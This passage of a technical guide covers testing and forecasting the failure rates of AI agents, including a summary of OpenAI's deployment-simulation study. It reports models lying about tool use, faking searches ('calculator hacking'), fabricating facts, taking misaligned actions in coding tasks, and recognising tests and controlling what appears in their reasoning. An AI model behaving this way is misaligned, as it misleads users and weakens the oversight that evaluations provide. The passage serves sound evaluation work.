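Fixing problems that a suite finds can remove evidence that the suite works. If a test exposes a problem with outdated documents and the shop fixes it before release, production has no such failure to match, so the perturbation type looks useless even though it worked. Suppose that two of the five types without a match had led to fixes, and that these fixes prevented ten distinct failures during the holdout period. Counting those failures would raise the coverage to (22 + 10) / (40 + 10) = 64%.

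The shop should therefore keep a list of every fix that a test prompted. To estimate what each fix prevented, it can run the unfixed agent offline on holdout conversations in which the condition occurred. It should report this figure separately from the 55%, because the figure counts failures that never happened in production. The shop can also look at a part of the business that doesn't use the suite. In the Google study, only about 11% of the bug fixes were in code for which developers had mutation testing switched on, so mutation testing had probably prevented few of the bugs the study was meant to find.

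Some failures go unrecorded. If two sources find failures independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose customer complaints revealed 30 of the 40 recorded failures, and reviewers who read a random sample of conversations found 20, including ten of the 30 that customers had reported. If the reviewers also found one in three of all failures, their 20 finds imply a total of about 60, so about 20 are missing from the record. The suite's coverage of all 60 could be from 22 / 60 = 37% to 42 / 60 = 70%, depending on how many of the missing 20 it covers.

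The true total is probably higher than 60, because failures that are hard for customers to see are often hard for reviewers too. Even so, a rough range is better than treating the record as complete.

Requiring failures to be reproducible can also bias the record. Just and colleagues had to discard every fault that no automated test could reproduce, so their 73% doesn't cover such faults. They also note that developers don't enter every bug in the tracker, and that a developer's experience affects whether a fix links to its bug report. A team that collects failures only from well-documented tickets may have the same problem.

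### Matches that are too easy

A rule such as "some test involves a tool error" matches almost every tool failure to a test. Coverage may then reach 90% even if the suite has no test for the late confirmation that led to a double refund.

The most convincing check on a match is to apply the repair that ended the production failure. The agent should fail the matched test before the repair and pass it afterwards. Just and colleagues used the same requirement to identify tests that expose a real fault. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so the shop has to repeat the test. If the agent fails 12 of 20 runs before the repair and one of 20 after it, the match is probably genuine. The check works best for narrow repairs, such as making the refund tool reject duplicate requests, because a broader change, such as a switch to a better model, could also make the agent pass many unrelated tests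 that it used to fail.

When the shop can recreate the real fault, for example by restoring an old document index, it can also compare how the real and injected faults affect many tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) includes one measure of this similarity, the Ochiai coefficient, among its criteria for good artificial faults. The coefficient is the number of tests that both faults cause to fail, divided by the square root of the product of the two faults' failure totals. If the injected fault breaks four tests, the real one breaks nine, and both break three of the same tests, the coefficient is 3 / √(4 × 9) = 0.5. The faults that Khanfir and colleagues built from bug reports had a median coefficient of 0.58, compared with 0 for ordinary mutants.

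A version for systems that fail only some of the time appears in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025). Let mₜ be the chance that test t detects the injected fault, and rₜ the chance that it detects the real one. Then

coupling strength = Σ min(mₜ, rₜ) / Σ mₜ

Suppose that three tests detect the injected fault with chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the real one with chances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The coupling strength is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / 1.2 = 0.83. This is high because the real fault also affects the tests that the injected fault affects, but the calculation leaves out the third test, which only the real fault breaks. Dividing instead by the sum of the larger chance for each test takes the third test into account and gives 1.0 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.53. The injected fault reproduces only part of what the real one does, so the shop may need to make it more severe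 or add a second condition.

The shop can also test its reviewers by mixing ten invented production failures with the real ones. Each invented failure has the same trigger as a test in the suite but a different mechanism or effect. In one, for example, the confirmation of a refund is late and the agent tells the customer that the request was refused. If the reviewers match this failure and several of the other invented ones to tests that don't reproduce them, the shop should tighten the matching rule and have new reviewers repeat the matching.

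## Forecasting failure rates before release and scoring the forecasts afterwards

Failure coverage shows which production failures a suite can reproduce, but not whether the suite gives the right failure rates. To check the rates, a team has to write down its predictions before a release and measure the same failures afterwards. *Rate calibration* is how close the predicted rates come to the observed ones. The fullest published check of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the company's method, Deployment Simulation, on three releases of the models behind ChatGPT.

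### Replaying past conversations

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace model Y with model X. Its researchers take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message and have X write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they freeze a grader, which is a set of instructions that another model follows to judge replies. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X.

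Replaying logged conversations keeps the real proportions and combinations of conditions, just as copying conditions from a log into test tasks does. But replay needs no perturbation model, because it uses the conversations themselves. If the shop replayed its own log, it would also test conditions it had never thought to list, such as customers who switch language.

Replay can only test what happened in the sample. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With only 10,000 logged conversations, the shop's limit would be closer to 1 in 10,000. A stress suite, by contrast, can delay the refund confirmation in every test, however rarely that happens in production. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting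 for it afterwards, but leave this to future work.

Replay also keeps the old model's side of the conversation. If the shop's new agent would ask for the order number at the start, a real conversation with it would go differently from the replayed one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates, though this may not hold for an agent whose early mistakes carry over into later steps. And a team with a new product has no conversations to replay.

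### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. Conversations with an agent like the shop's would fall in that last group, so the results provide little direct evidence about such agents.

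For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. They measured accuracy mainly by *multiplicative error*:

error = max(predicted rate / actual rate, actual rate / predicted rate)

If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 20 and a forecast of 5 both have an error of 2, the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so each rate was estimated as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies among N. Across the three releases, the median error was 1.5.

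The Deployment Simulation forecasts were compared with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It resembles a stress suite built to find weaknesses, and it covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, the rates for these nine kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of seven (54%).

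Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it could not detect a change in either direction. On the other ten large changes, simulation got nine right and Challenging Prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation got eight right and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

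The other baseline forecast assumed no change from the previous model's rates, and it was much harder to beat. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
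| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and also wrong about the direction of change.

Williams and colleagues had planned to compare the two forecasts by their *log loss*. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p and K of N replies turn out to show it, the loss is

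L(p) = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

which is smallest when p equals the observed rate K/N. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test gave no support for the claim that it beats the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). Three behaviours largely decided this. Simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Log loss depends mainly on common behaviours. A forecast for extremist content that was 3.5 times too low hardly affected the total, although a company may care more about that than about fabricated facts.

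Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. But this split favours simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by at least that factor in the first group. A team also can't know before the release which behaviours will be in that group.

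The study reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. But some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that assigns higher rates to the common ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The two forecasts also have nearly equal median errors, at about 1.5.

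### How blind the forecasts were

A forecast is most convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so these main forecasts were blind to the outcome even though they came after the release. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

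After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the forecasts they were comparing simulation against. One was in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Both had made simulation look better than it was. Correcting the first weakened the evidence that simulation beats Challenging Prompts from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and they say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation. Challenging Prompts was also fairly easy to beat, because each of its estimates came from a line fitted to only three earlier models.

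They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies, and the audit found none. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence that it does is one retrospective test on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, which showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before release.

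### Where the errors came from

A replay can give the wrong rate because the conversations are out of date or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Three comparisons separate the two causes.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in production | The environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations |
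| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in production | Both |

Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) for its rate in production. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left bracket is the error from the conversations, and the right bracket is the error from the environment. They correspond to wrong shares and unrealistic conditions, the two parts of the mismatch formula for stress suites. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations double the forecast failure rate and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast will be accurate despite both errors.

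With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies came from different software than the replies ChatGPT's users receive, which has since been fixed. They also mention tools whose state can't easily be restored. Calculator hacking requires a browser, so it may be especially sensitive to how the simulation handles that tool.

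The conversations mattered less, perhaps because only a few months separated the releases. The rates varied from week to week under the same model, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change between models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Still, Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a long period.

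The shop can measure its environment error without a new agent by replaying last month's conversations with its current agent and comparing the failure rate with the one recorded in production. If the agent wrongly refused 2% of refunds in production but wrongly refuses 4% in the replay, something in the replay is unrealistic, and a forecast for any new agent will probably have the same error.

Part of any such error is chance. If two samples of equal size have the same true rate and contain K₁ and K₂ cases, the multiplicative error will stay below roughly

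exp(1.645 × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂))

nine times out of ten. With ten cases in each sample this limit is 2.1, and with 100 it is 1.3. A shop that predicts ten wrong refusals and then observes 18 in a sample of the same size has no good reason to blame its method.

### Simulating the tools

Restoring the environment is hardest for agents that use tools. One run of a coding agent can involve hundreds of calls that read or change files and services. If an unreleased model repeated those calls on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Likewise, replaying the shop's conversations with the real refund tool would pay out real money.

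Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' replies instead. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. To test the realism, they showed another model the real ending of a run and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. Without extra information, the simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had:

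- the original run, so that it could repeat the recorded reply to an identical call;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and the replies to them;
- read-only access to network services.

The recording of the original run is useful for stress testing because it contains real faults, such as timeouts, that the simulator can repeat. It is less helpful once the new agent does something different from the original run, and the simulator could be unrealistic at those points without this being visible in the overall pass rate of 49.5%.

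The result also depends on the judge, as with any classifier test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge was a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it mistook simulated endings for real ones 42% of the time. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex runs, which produced misbehaviour rates that matched the real ones roughly to within the margin of error.

### Whether models recognise the test

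A model may behave better in a test than in production if it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition using GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations, and conventional tests of coding, mathematics and alignment.

| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
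| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The conventional tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The shop can ask a model the same question about its perturbed tests and its real conversations.

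Models more often recognized that they were being tested in a later simulation with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Several models produced the original runs, so a fair comparison for Astra would use its own production traffic. For reasoning about graders and monitors, a related measure, OpenAI reports almost identical rates in production and simulation.

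In the main result, Astra's runs received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's received 73, a reduction of 53% (95% interval roughly 30% to 70%). When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%, so awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain it. Unexpressed awareness still might, and the same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

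### Forecasts since June 2026

The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, shows a more accurate simulation. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI didn't score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the card, because it had changed its simulation so much that the predicted and actual rates were no longer comparable. This is a serious gap, because the method's main attraction is that anyone with the data can check the forecasts. A team can avoid it by keeping the old graders working and running them once more on production conversations before switching to new ones.

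The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. This is only a partial check, because OpenAI doesn't give the two figures side by side and some of the replayed conversations came from an early version of Sol.

OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which should remove any error that affects both equally. The idea can be tried on the GPT-5.4 data. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6 when the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor gives 36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. But over the nine kinds of disallowed content, this correction improves only four forecasts and leaves the other five about the same or worse,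 so the environment error evidently isn't the same for every model.

### What outsiders can do

Outside evaluators have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for publishing their chats. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of cases, significantly better than chance.

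An error of 2.44 is too large for most decisions that depend on a precise rate, but small enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 100,000 replies from one that occurs in 1 of 1,000. An evaluator can also replay the same conversations with models from several companies. Some graders rely on a model's full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may suit ChatGPT better than its competitors because the conversations came from earlier OpenAI models. Only the company that runs a model can score the forecasts, because outsiders don't have the production rates.

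The Brazilian bank Nubank made a related comparison, using simulated customers instead of replayed messages. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares failure scores from 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each of four versions of a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The largest error was a simulated score of 0.556, compared with 0.437 in production.

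The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74, but this is weak evidence because, with only four versions, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. A cruder simulator, a language model with simple instructions, ranked the best version last.

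Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor that handles more kinds of request. In a live trial against the old agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. This doesn't show how well the simulation forecast results with customers, since the two agents differed in many ways. To find out, Nubank would have to give some customers a version that did badly in simulation and see whether it also does badly with them.

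## Correcting the perturbation model and stating what a stress test shows

When production results contradict a forecast, the shop first has to find which part of the perturbation model is wrong. It can sort a sample of production conversations by condition and compare each condition's share and failure rate with those in the suite. If only the shares differ, the shop can correct the forecast without another test. If some conversations fit none of the tested conditions, the suite lacks an axis or a combination. If the agent's failure rate under a condition is much higher or lower in production than in the tests, the perturbation has the wrong form or severity.

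### Reweighting

Suppose the shop ran 300 tests on agent A, 100 each for typos, timeouts and outdated documents, while the production shares of these conditions are 80%, 5% and 15%. To reweight the results, it gives each test a weight w, the condition's share in production divided by its share in the suite. A typo test gets 0.80 / (1/3) = 2.4, a timeout test 0.15 and an outdated-document test 0.45. Reweighting lowers A's failure rate from 14% to 4.6%, the same result as the production-weighted sum.

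The 100 typo tests now largely determine the result, so it is less precise than 300 tests would suggest. The *effective sample size* is

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 300² / (100 × 2.4² + 100 × 0.15² + 100 × 0.45²) ≈ 150

This is a rule of thumb, and it assumes that results vary equally under every condition. It works well for agent B, which fails 12%, 6% and 12% of the time. A fails only 2% of the typo tests, so the results with the most weight hardly vary, and its 300 tests are worth about 290. The standard error can be calculated directly, with nᵢ tests for condition i:

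√(Σ pᵢ² fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / nᵢ)

The standard error is 1.2 percentage points for A and 2.6 for B, which gives 95% intervals of about 2% to 7% for A and 6.5% to 17% for B. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference between the agents is 7.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 12.8, so A is still the better choice.

The shares are also estimates, but if they come from a sample of 400 conversations, A's standard error rises only from 1.23 to 1.27 points. The shop would therefore gain more from running more tests than from reading more logs. It would get the most precise forecast by dividing the tests in proportion to pᵢ√(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)). For A's next 300 tests, that means about 187 with typos, 38 with timeouts and 75 with outdated documents.

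### Conditions without tests

Reweighting can't help with a missing axis, but the shop can still calculate how much the omission could matter. If R is the failure rate under the tested conditions and u is the share of traffic outside them, then

(1 − u)R ≤ true failure rate ≤ (1 − u)R + u

With R at 4.6% and u at 3%, the true failure rate is about 4.5% if the agent never fails in the untested conversations and 7.5% if it always does. The range is always as wide as u, so more tests of typos or timeouts won't narrow it. Including the sampling error in R widens the range to roughly 2% to 10%.

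The 3% has to be estimated from a sample. If 12 of 400 sampled conversations fit no tested condition, the true share could be as high as 5.2%, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 7.5% to 9.6%.

Even a few tests of the missing condition narrow the estimate a lot. If the shop writes 20 and A fails five, A's failure rate under that condition is probably between 11% and 47%, and its overall rate is then between 4.8% and 5.9%. The shop may not need these tests to choose between A and B. If the untested conversations make up less than about 6.6% of traffic, then on the measured rates A would fail less often than B overall, even if A failed in all of those conversations and B in none.

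A combination of perturbations that is missing from the perturbation model needs its own tests too. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) applied 15,456 single perturbations and a set of mixed ones to tool-calling agents. It found that results for a mixture of two perturbations can't be inferred from results for the more harmful one.

### Perturbations with the wrong form

Suppose A fails 30% of the tests in which the order tool promptly returns a timeout message, but 60% of the production conversations in which the tool returns nothing for a minute. Doubling the test failure rate would give the right production figure for A, but it could be wrong for another agent. For example, an agent that stops waiting after ten seconds might fail equally often in both cases.

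The shop should rebuild the perturbation from recorded cases instead. It can take 30 recorded timeouts, use 20 to reproduce what reached the agent and when, and reserve the other 10 to check the result. If the agent fails about as often with the rebuilt perturbation as in the 10 reserved cases, the rebuilt version is at least plausible, though 10 cases can reveal only a large error. When only a few cases exist, the shop can vary the features that differ between them, such as the length of the delay, and leave everything else as recorded.

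### Updating the suite and retiring tests

AWS recommends running tests of known failures whenever the agent's behaviour changes, and adding scenarios from production incidents every quarter. Its guidance, *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, also covers changes in business processes, such as a late approval or another team changing the format of the agent's input. Teams often miss these changes because all the software still works.

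A fixed schedule is only a fallback, and the best interval is unknown. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the timing of monitoring among the field's open questions. The shop can also respond to particular changes.

| Change | What the shop should redo |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | Run all the tests again |
| New customers, a new season or a sale | Count shares and severities again, then reweight |
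| A new or altered tool | Look for new conditions and rebuild that tool's faults |
| A changed policy or approval process | Check the answer keys and add the new conditions |
| A production incident | Add a regression test and look for similar failures |

Failure rates need to be measured again for each new AI model, because even the ranking of the perturbation axes by harm can change. In AgentRobustBench, rewording did little harm and tool errors did a lot. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which often kept working when tools failed but could still fail when a request was reworded. The tests and the models both differed, and most of the models in AgentRobustBench were much smaller.

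Reweighting takes little enough work to do every month. If a share δ of traffic moves from condition j to condition i, the forecast changes by δ(fᵢ − fⱼ). For A, moving five percentage points of traffic from typos to timeouts raises the forecast failure rate by 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for moving it to outdated documents, so the shop should watch its timeouts most closely.

A test can be removed when its condition can no longer occur, for example because the shop has replaced the tool. A test that every version passes can run less often, but its result has to stay in the forecast. If the shop dropped typos because A nearly always handles them, the forecast would be based only on the other two conditions and would give a failure rate of 15%. Regression tests from incidents should stay as long as the feature they protect exists.

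### The case against matching production

A good argument against making a stress suite resemble production at all is that severe failures often occur only under rare conditions, and a representative sample mostly contains ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

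The shop has a milder version of this problem. Suppose refund confirmations arrive late in one conversation in 2,000. A representative suite of 300 tests has a 14% chance of including at least one such case. If the shop instead runs 100 tests with a late confirmation and A pays twice in 40 of them, the shop has found a serious fault and probably has enough examples to repair it.

Past traffic can also be a poor guide to future traffic. Williams and colleagues note that traffic can change because of new applications, third-party tools, world events and seasons. They also warn that a model with new abilities may create risks that old conversations don't reveal, no matter how they are sampled. For example, if the shop plans to let its agent change delivery addresses next month, last month's log won't contain any failed address changes, and waiting for some to occur would defeat the purpose of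 testing.

The reply is that such a suite finds weaknesses but can't by itself yield a failure rate. A's 40 failures in 100 tests don't mean that it pays twice in 40% of conversations. The rate becomes available only because the shop knows how common late confirmations are:

(1 / 2,000) × 0.40 = 0.02%

That is about 200 duplicate refunds in a million conversations. The estimate is far better than a representative suite of the same size could provide, but it is only as accurate as the figure of one in 2,000. No such figure exists yet for the address changes, so the shop can report only how the agent did in the tests.

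The conditions must also be possible, so a builder should be able to describe a chain of events in the actual system that would produce each one. If the chat window cuts off messages at 2,000 characters, testing a 50,000-character message wastes effort, and fixing the agent to handle it could make the agent worse at handling conditions that can occur. A condition that has never occurred is acceptable if it meets this requirement.

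These arguments are reasonably compatible. The shop can test rare conditions as often as it likes, provided that each perturbation has a realistic form and the shop weights the results by production shares before quoting a failure rate. The cost of each failure is another reason to test rare conditions heavily. If a typo failure costs €2 and a duplicate refund costs €80, duplicate refunds are 80 times rarer than typo failures but cost the shop half as much per conversation (1.6 cents compared with 3.2 cents).

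### Training on broad variation

Some builders hope that a wide range of perturbations will prepare a system even for conditions they didn't include. A robotics training method called *domain randomization* is based on this idea. Engineers train a robot in simulations that vary textures, masses, friction and sensor noise, so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the robot has experienced.

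Zhou and colleagues tried this with the perturbations from AgentRobustBench. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct tool calls. They followed the existing ToolRL method but replaced its roughly 4,000 ordinary tasks with perturbed ones, drawn equally from 16 types of perturbation covering reworded text, confusing tool lists and misleading tool descriptions. They deliberately left the six runtime faults, such as timeouts and server errors, out of training, and then tested the model on them.

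| Model | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with runtime faults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ToolRL training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Trained on half ordinary, half perturbed tasks | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |
| Trained on perturbed tasks only | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

The original model had a gap of 23.7 points between its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under runtime faults. Training on ordinary tasks widened the gap to 31.5 points. Training on perturbed tasks instead left it at 23.1 points, about 27% smaller than after ordinary training, although the model had never seen a runtime fault in training. Half the dose worked just as well. The benefit of perturbed training was therefore mostly that it avoided the damage done by ordinary training. Compared with the original model, accuracy under runtime faults rose by only about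 4 points, most of which matches the rise in ordinary accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to more persistent retrying. Over 1,194 tests with runtime faults, failures fell from 808 to 702. Failures with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. These counts fit their explanation, but retrying isn't a general ability to handle faults, since it could also make the shop's agent pay a refund twice.

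They also trained a model on reworded text and confusing tool lists, then tested it on misleading tool descriptions. Accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. When the training set, at the same size, also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. The unrelated perturbations alone provided a little over a third of that gain. Training on varied perturbations seems useful when the production conditions are unknown, but it is a weak substitute for training on the conditions that will occur. Both results come from one small model and concern training, so they support broad test suites only indirectly.

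### What the AI Act and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its operating environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

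This ties resilience to the real environment, but the article neither lists faults to test nor explicitly requires test conditions to resemble that environment. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

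The duties don't apply yet. An amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to have technical standards ready first. These standards may include more detail about testing.

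The Generative AI Profile (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary but more explicit. It recommends that organisations demonstrate performance under conditions similar to deployment, document how far the results generalise, and avoid extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also suggests chaos testing to find unforeseen failures and field testing to estimate how likely they are, so it supports testing under both unusual and representative conditions.

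NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, adds advice on reporting. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should consider how results relate to real use, quantify uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's intended scope. An August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), describes how an organisation can build an evaluation around its own objectives. Neither announcement sets a numerical standard for how closely a test must match production.

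### Wording the result

A claim needs enough evidence of the right kind. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes content validity, which is whether an evaluation covers the relevant cases, from criterion validity, which is whether its results agree with an accepted standard. For the shop, failure coverage is evidence of content validity, and a comparison with real conditions is evidence of criterion validity.

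Testers should also state whether their claim concerns the tests themselves or conversations like them. NIST's AI 800-3 (2026) makes this distinction for benchmarks. If the shop runs each of its 300 tests ten times, it learns A's failure rate on those tests very precisely. It learns much less about other conversations, because it still has only 100 examples of typos.

*ToolRobustBench* is a good example of how to limit claims about stress-test results. It states that some general findings should carry over to live tools, such as the finding that success on unperturbed tasks doesn't predict robustness. But it describes its absolute success rates as specific to its controlled setting, because live services add things like authentication, rate limits and lasting side effects.

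The shop could word its own results as follows.

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Test results only | "Agent A failed 42 of 300 perturbed tests: 2 of 100 with typos, 30 of 100 with timeouts and 10 of 100 with outdated documents." |
| Test results and an incident report | "A failed 12 of 40 tests in which two tools were down at once. This has happened in production, but we don't know how often." |
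| Test results and shares from a log | "In conversations like the 400 we sampled in June, we expect A to fail about 4.6% of the time (95% interval 2% to 7%). This excludes the 3% of conversations with conditions we didn't test. Allowing for them, the rate could be 2% to 10%." |
| Agreement between generated and real inputs | "A failed less often than B with generated typos and with real ones, so we expect it to handle typos better in production." |
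| A coverage check on a holdout period | "The suite reproduced 22 of the 40 failures recorded in the holdout period (55%, interval 40% to 69%)." |
| No failures after a repair | "The repaired agent paid no refund twice in 100 tests with a late confirmation. Its failure rate in such tests is probably below 3%." |
| Earlier forecasts scored against production | "Over the last three releases, half of our forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. For this release, we forecast 4.6%." |

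Each statement also needs the agent's version and the dates of any logs it is based on. If timeouts rise from 5% to 10% of conversations in July and typos fall to 75%, A's expected failure rate becomes 6.0%. The first statement in the table is still correct, but the forecast of 4.6% is out of date.
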